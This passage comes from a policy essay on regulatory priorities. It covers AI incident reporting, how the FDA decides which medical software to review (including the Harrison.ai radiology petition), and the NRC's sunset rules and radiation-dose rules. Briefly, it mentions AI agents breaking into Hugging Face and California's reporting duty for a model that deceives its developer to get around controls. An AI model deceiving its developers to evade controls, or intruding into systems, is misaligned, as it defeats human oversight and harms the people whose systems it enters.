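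The NTSB's probable cause for the midair collision over the Potomac River included the FAA's failure to regularly review helicopter routes and the available data. The FAA had also not acted on local controllers' recommendations about known conflict areas, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. An investigator said that FAA staff missed the pattern because they mostly examined near misses one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule. She also said that managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility look bad, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash*. Collecting reports of near misses is therefore of little use unless someone is responsible for looking for patterns and the regulator has to respond to what they find.

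### Reporting duties for AI

Most duties to report AI incidents begin only when somebody has been hurt.

| Rule | What a company must report | Near misses? |
|---|---|---|
| US medical device rules | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again | Yes |
| US order on automated vehicles | Certain crashes | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, once the duties apply | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law | No |
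| California's SB 53, the most powerful models | Three kinds of incident that involve actual harm, and one in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls | Only the deception |

The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody. California's duty would therefore cover an identical event only if it counted as the fourth kind of event, which excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

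Doctors have proposed a broader system for their own field. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) asked the FDA to let radiologists and hospitals, as well as manufacturers, report directly when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The American College of Radiology (2026) suggested a national registry that would compare each tool's results across hospitals. Bommasani and colleagues recommended that California collect reports of harmful events caused by AI more generally.

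Such systems work best where trained people are already watching, like pilots, who may see the mountain if they descend too early. Someone whom a chatbot wrongly reassures about chest pain may never learn that the advice was bad. RSNA warns that even radiology AI can fail without anyone noticing, by missing something on a scan.

Suppose an AI scan reader and a health chatbot each make 1,000 harmful errors a year. If radiologists report one error in 20 and chatbot users report one in 1,000, the regulator receives 50 reports about the scan reader and one about the chatbot. If it sets priorities by counting reports, it will send more inspectors to the field it already inspects. A reporting system can therefore reinforce inherited priorities.

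Regulators need to investigate the AI uses that nobody watches. They could require the maker of a popular chatbot to draw a random sample of health conversations, have independent doctors grade the answers, and publish the results along with the number of users. This would measure how often the answers are unsafe, but not what people did afterwards. Users would also need assurance that nobody could identify them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can already order companies to provide information for a study, and did so in September 2025 with seven companies that offer companion chatbots.

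### Defining scope by what software does to people

Under the Cures Act, a program that analyses a medical image is a device, however little influence it has over the patient's treatment. A replacement for that criterion could ignore the type of data and require review before sale if all of these were true:

- The maker intends people to rely on the software for a decision about a particular patient, or should expect them to.
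- A wrong output could lead to death or serious injury.
- The person relying on it probably would not notice the error in time.

The maker would supply evidence on each point, including tests with real users, and the FDA would decide whether to review the product. Some products would come under review, and others would no longer need it.

| Product | Review under the image criterion? | Review under the replacement? | Reason |
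|---|---|---|---|
| Program that marks tumours on mammograms | Yes | Yes | A radiologist may trust the absence of a mark |
| Program that measures a bone on an X-ray | Yes | No | A doctor can check the measurement |
| Program that moves urgent scans up a queue | Yes | Probably not | A radiologist still reads every scan |
| Assistant that drafts treatment plans from written notes | No | Yes | A doctor may not notice a missing test |
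| Program that shows a drug's standard dose and its source | No | No | A doctor can read the source |
| Health chatbot for the public | No, in practice | Yes | Most users cannot judge the advice |

RSNA supports the principle, as it wants the FDA to concentrate on AI that directly influences clinical decisions or patients' outcomes. But it would probably object to the result of applying the principle to queue software, because it lists wrong prioritisation among the silent failures it fears.

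The replacement would be harder to apply than the image criterion. Predicting whether doctors will notice an error requires a study, and companies would dispute the findings. Some companies would add a warning telling users to check everything, then claim that users do. The wording could also cover search engines and health websites. Setting a minimum number of users would keep the workload manageable and take into account how many people are exposed, which regulators now largely ignore.

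### Ranking risks on a schedule

A regulator could estimate the present risk of each AI use every few years, including uses it doesn't oversee, and publish the ranking. The EPA's 1987 exercise showed that a ranking can leave an agency's priorities largely unchanged, so a law would have to require a response. For example, the regulator might have 180 days either to propose more oversight for the riskiest unreviewed uses and less for the safest reviewed ones, or to explain publicly why not.

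US device law already has two procedures for loosening oversight. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025) explains that at least every five years the agency must list the types of moderate-risk device that no longer need 510(k) clearance. Companies can also petition for an exemption, and if the FDA doesn't respond within 180 days, the law treats the petition as granted. Petitions for stricter rules are not granted automatically in this way. The European Commission's yearly review of the AI Act's list can lead to stricter or looser oversight, but the first review changed nothing.

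Estimates of harm would often be too uncertain to rank AI uses. Plausible estimates for health chatbots in the United States range from 150 to 65,000 people harmed a year, so these chatbots could rank near the bottom or near the top. For a use like this, it would be sensible to require data collection before the next ranking. Officials would also have to rank harms to health and harms to rights separately, leaving politicians to choose between the two lists.

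### Expiry dates for old rules

An April 2025 executive order required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees U.S. civilian nuclear power and radioactive materials, to put expiry dates in its rules. The NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2025) set the date at one year after the change took effect. Before a rule expires, the public can comment on its costs and benefits, and the NRC can extend the date as often as it likes.

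The NRC decided that the order did not cover rules it needs to protect the public or rules that are part of its licensing system, which together make up the vast majority of its rules. It then chose some that it considered useless, including procedures for fast-track hearings that nobody had ever used, procedures for assessing reactor sites that nobody had used since the 1970s, and several duplicate record-keeping rules.

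The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also chose to set an expiry date for a rule it adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which requires designers of new reactors to assess what would happen if a large airliner hit the plant. The agency argued that the rule's cost outweighed its benefit and that newer rules covered the same danger. It received eleven comments on the whole package, some of which raised serious objections to letting the aircraft rule expire. The NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2026) withdrew that rule's expiry date until the agency could answer the objections, and let the rest of the package take effect.

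Expiry dates removed rules that hardly anyone would miss, while the rule inherited from an injury survived its first challenge. That rule may deserve to stay. When the NRC adopted it, the agency calculated its costs but not its benefits, so there was no good estimate to consult later. An expiry date is much more useful if, when writing the rule, the agency starts collecting the evidence it will need later.

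If an agency is too short-staffed or distracted to act, a rule with an expiry date lapses, while a rule with only a review date stays in force. Review dates are safer for rules against rare disasters, because years without an accident prove little. Expiry dates suit precautions against risks that nobody has measured yet. Laws on companion chatbots, many of them written soon after a teenager's death, could reasonably include a review date and a requirement to measure whether users are safer.

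### The Harrison.ai petition

On 22 October 2025, Harrison.ai, an Australian company whose software reads chest X-rays and brain scans, asked the FDA to exempt many radiology programs from 510(k) clearance, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review. The petition covered software that detects suspicious areas, assesses whether they are cancer, or does both, as well as triage software that alerts radiologists to urgent scans.

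Under the petition, a company would have qualified if it already had a similar clearance. Triage software would have required an earlier triage clearance, but for the other types, a clearance for any one of them would have been enough. The company would also have had to monitor the product after sale, train users and disclose more about how the software worked. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reported the petition's argument that the FDA already had the power to make this change and had granted a partial exemption in 2018.

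Harrison.ai's *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* argues from patients' needs. The company says the United States may be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, and that AI assists with only about 1% of the country's diagnostic radiology tasks. Its US clearances cover 13 findings, and it wants to sell a tool there that looks for more than 100 on one scan, which it already sells in other countries.

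The FDA considers four questions when it decides on an exemption:

- Does this type of device have a significant history of misleading claims or inherent risks?
- Is it well established what makes the device safe and effective?
- Would users notice a harmful change in the device before it hurt anyone, or would the change add little risk?
- Would changes be unlikely to move the device into another risk class?

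None of these compares the device with products outside the FDA's review, so the agency could not consider whether radiology software faces stricter rules than a riskier chatbot.

Most of the 48 comments opposed the petition. RSNA argued that success with mammograms does not predict success with lung nodules or brain scans, and that the exemption would shift risk from developers to patients. The American College of Radiology was less categorical. It worried that a rush of new products would overwhelm the FDA and that small practices could not afford to test software themselves. It also pointed out that the public would lose the summaries the FDA publishes with each clearance. If the FDA granted the petition, the College wanted the exemption to cover only the product types the petition named, or a narrower set, and to require participation in an independent registry. The College had a good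 argument for this condition, but it also had an interest in it because it runs such a registry.

The FDA refused on 1 April 2026. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, gives its main reasons:

- Clearance of one product doesn't show that a company can develop the next one properly.
- Detecting a suspicious area and judging whether it is cancer are different tasks that need different tests.
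- The company would have assessed its own product's risk and designed its own monitoring, and the FDA would have had no way to check the plan.
- Radiologists can't always see that the software is wrong. A doctor may need a biopsy to find out whether a mark on a mammogram is a false alarm.

Over several years, the FDA put every application under one product code on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests or results. Many of the companies already had a clearance for similar software. The FDA took this as proof that experienced companies still make mistakes. Harrison.ai replied that if everyone fails, the FDA should reconsider what it asks for.

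Either could be right. To find out, someone would have to compare the programs companies first submitted with the versions the FDA eventually cleared. If the later versions were more accurate, or the worst programs never reached the market, the holds protected patients. If companies only added paperwork, the standard is too demanding. The FDA has the records and could publish the comparison without naming any company.

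The refusal seems right for cancer software but less convincing for triage. A false alarm from triage software moves a scan up the queue, but a radiologist still has to read it before anyone orders a biopsy. Harrison.ai weakened its case by covering both in one petition. A petition limited to triage software, with an outside registry to detect whether radiologists become less careful, would better test whether the FDA can drop a requirement that has become unnecessary.

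The FDA suggested another route, the predetermined change control plan. A company describes future updates when it applies for clearance, and if the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those updates without applying again. This helps with improvements to an existing product but does much less for a new one. RSNA wants the plans to be stricter and mandatory.

### Radiation doses

The NRC's review of its radiation rules has gone further than Harrison.ai's petition, partly because the president ordered the review. The rules use the linear no-threshold model, in which extra cancer risk is proportional to dose, even at the lowest doses. Scientists commonly estimate about one extra cancer death for every 2,000 person-rem. A person-rem is one rem, a unit of dose, received by one person. Americans get about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources.

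10,000 people × 1 rem ÷ 2,000 = 5 extra deaths

1,000,000 people × 0.01 rem ÷ 2,000 = 5 extra deaths

Nobody could detect those five deaths, because about 20% of Americans die of solid cancers anyway. A group of 10,000 would expect 2,000 such deaths without the radiation, and that number would typically vary by about 40 in either direction by chance. Studies of atomic bomb survivors show cancer rising in proportion to dose down to about 10 rem, but below that the model is an extrapolation.

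If every dose of radiation carries some risk, staying under a legal limit is not enough. For about 50 years, the United States has therefore required nuclear plants, hospitals and laboratories to keep doses below a maximum of 5 rem a year for most workers and also "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA. Scientific American's *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* explains that operators must keep trying to reduce doses even when they are within the limits.

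It is hard to decide when to stop spending to reduce a risk. The NRC values each person-rem of radiation exposure avoided at about $5,200, or roughly $10 million per death avoided. In its experience, nuclear plants generally set their own spending benchmarks well above that. Spending at those levels is excessive even if the linear model of radiation risk is correct.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the model and ALARA, and to consider fixed limits instead. The order said they "lack sound scientific basis", according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Four years earlier the NRC had rejected three petitions to abandon the model because it found no compelling evidence for the petitioners' claim that low doses of radiation are good for people.

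The NRC responded in July 2026 with a proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*. It kept the linear model because scientists have not agreed on a better one. It also declined to rely on fixed limits alone, because that would require a dose below which radiation causes no cancer. Recent research suggests that any such dose would be no higher than 1 rem, well below what a worker may legally receive in a year.

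The NRC proposes to delete the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Operators would instead have to take specified precautions as doses rise towards the limit, so they would know when they had done enough. The agency considered clarifying the word "reasonably" but concluded that this would not solve the problem for long.

*As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reports that Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, says the limits are not changing and the agency is only removing ambiguity. The standard limits would stay the same, but the proposal adds exceptions. Workers could exceed certain annual limits if their total dose over several years stayed low enough, and operators could apply for higher limits for the public in particular cases. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken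 Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* objects that the NRC is weakening protection while confirming the science behind it.

The NRC estimates that the change would save industry and regulators about $10.5 million a year in total. At $5,200 per person-rem, a rise in total exposure of about 2,000 person-rem a year would cancel that saving. Under the linear model, that exposure corresponds to one cancer death, so on these figures the proposal is worth it only if it leads to less than about one extra death a year. This rough calculation omits benefits that the NRC could not quantify, such as faster construction of new reactors. It also depends on what plants do once ALARA is gone. The NRC expects most existing reactors to change little, but in that case the savings may be small too.

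The Department of Energy dropped ALARA in January 2026 without directly replacing it, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The NRC took comments until 31 August on its own proposal to eliminate ALARA (American Nuclear Society, *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA*). Days before the deadline, Brumfiel (2026) described the agency as preparing to go ahead (*Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule*). The NRC's change still appears to be a proposal in early December.

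### Industry capture, one-way loosening and lost trust

Companies usually know more than regulators about their own products and have more to gain from lighter rules, so a review of old rules can become a way to grant companies' requests. The FDA resisted this in the Harrison.ai case by refusing to let manufacturers judge their own monitoring. The NRC was under pressure from the government, which wants to increase nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050, partly to supply AI data centres. To its credit, the agency kept a scientific model that the president's order had criticised, but an agency with a production target has a reason to underestimate risk. Independent data, such as a registry that manufacturers don't control or published records of workers' doses, help in both cases.

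Loosening one rule also does not by itself protect people the rules neglect. If the FDA exempted triage software, chatbots would not get more scrutiny as a result. Reviewers might have more time, but the agency could not simply reassign them. Companies' fees supply $3.9 billion of the $7.2 billion budget it requested for 2027, according to RAPS, and those fees are largely for work on products it already regulates. Similarly, money that a nuclear plant saves on ALARA will not go towards testing houses for radon. The EPA estimates that this natural radioactive gas causes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States, mostly through exposure at home.

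Only legislators can trade looser oversight of one AI use for stricter oversight of another, because the two changes often fall under different agencies or outside any agency's jurisdiction. One bill could exempt triage software and bring health chatbots under review. But bills meant to simplify regulation tend to attract more support for removing duties than for adding them. The EU's Digital Omnibus, for example, postponed or narrowed many duties and added one notable ban.

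The public will blame a regulator that loosens a rule if somebody is hurt afterwards, even if the change wasn't the cause. People may then demand a stricter rule than the original, which will make it harder to correct old priorities in the future. An agency can reduce this danger by announcing in advance what evidence would make it reverse the change, and by publishing that evidence as it arrives. That evidence could be a rise in the share of urgent scans that radiologists miss, in the case of triage software, or a rise in workers' average dose, in the case of radiation.

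### Who has the power to act

| Change | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Collect reports of near misses | The FDA for medical devices; Congress or the states for general chatbots | Parliament and Council, since the AI Act's duties begin with serious incidents |
| Bring an unreviewed use under review | The FDA for some medical software; Congress for most other uses | The Commission within the AI Act's eight areas; Parliament and Council for new areas |
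| Relax review | The FDA for moderate-risk devices; the NRC for its own rules; Congress for the definition of a device | The Commission for listed uses that no longer pose a significant risk; Parliament and Council for product laws |
| Set review or expiry dates | Agencies for their own rules; Congress for statutes | Parliament and Council |

The FDA has not used all its power to correct which medical software it regulates. Only Congress can remove the image criterion from the Cures Act, but the Act lets the FDA bring a type of exempt software back under device law if it finds the software reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The agency must first publish a proposal and take comments. It could use this power for text assistants that doctors can't adequately check, and exempt triage software under a separate power. Together these steps would achieve much of what the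 replacement criterion would, one type of product at a time.

The FDA could regulate health chatbots for the public under the existing definition of a medical device if it decides that their makers intend them for diagnosis. OpenAI would probably challenge such a decision in court, since it denies that purpose in its terms of use.

American agencies must answer significant public comments before they finish a rule, and courts can overturn rules the agencies have not justified. In the EU, Parliament or the Council can block a Commission change to the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. These checks slow corrections that add oversight as well as those that remove it, but they also make it harder for a company or a new government to remove a protection quietly.

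Existing regulators have limited power over companion chatbots. In the United States, the FDA can act only if the maker intends a medical use, and the FTC can punish deception but cannot require approval before sale, so stricter rules would have to come from Congress or the states. In the EU, stricter duties would probably need an amendment to the AI Act or a separate law.
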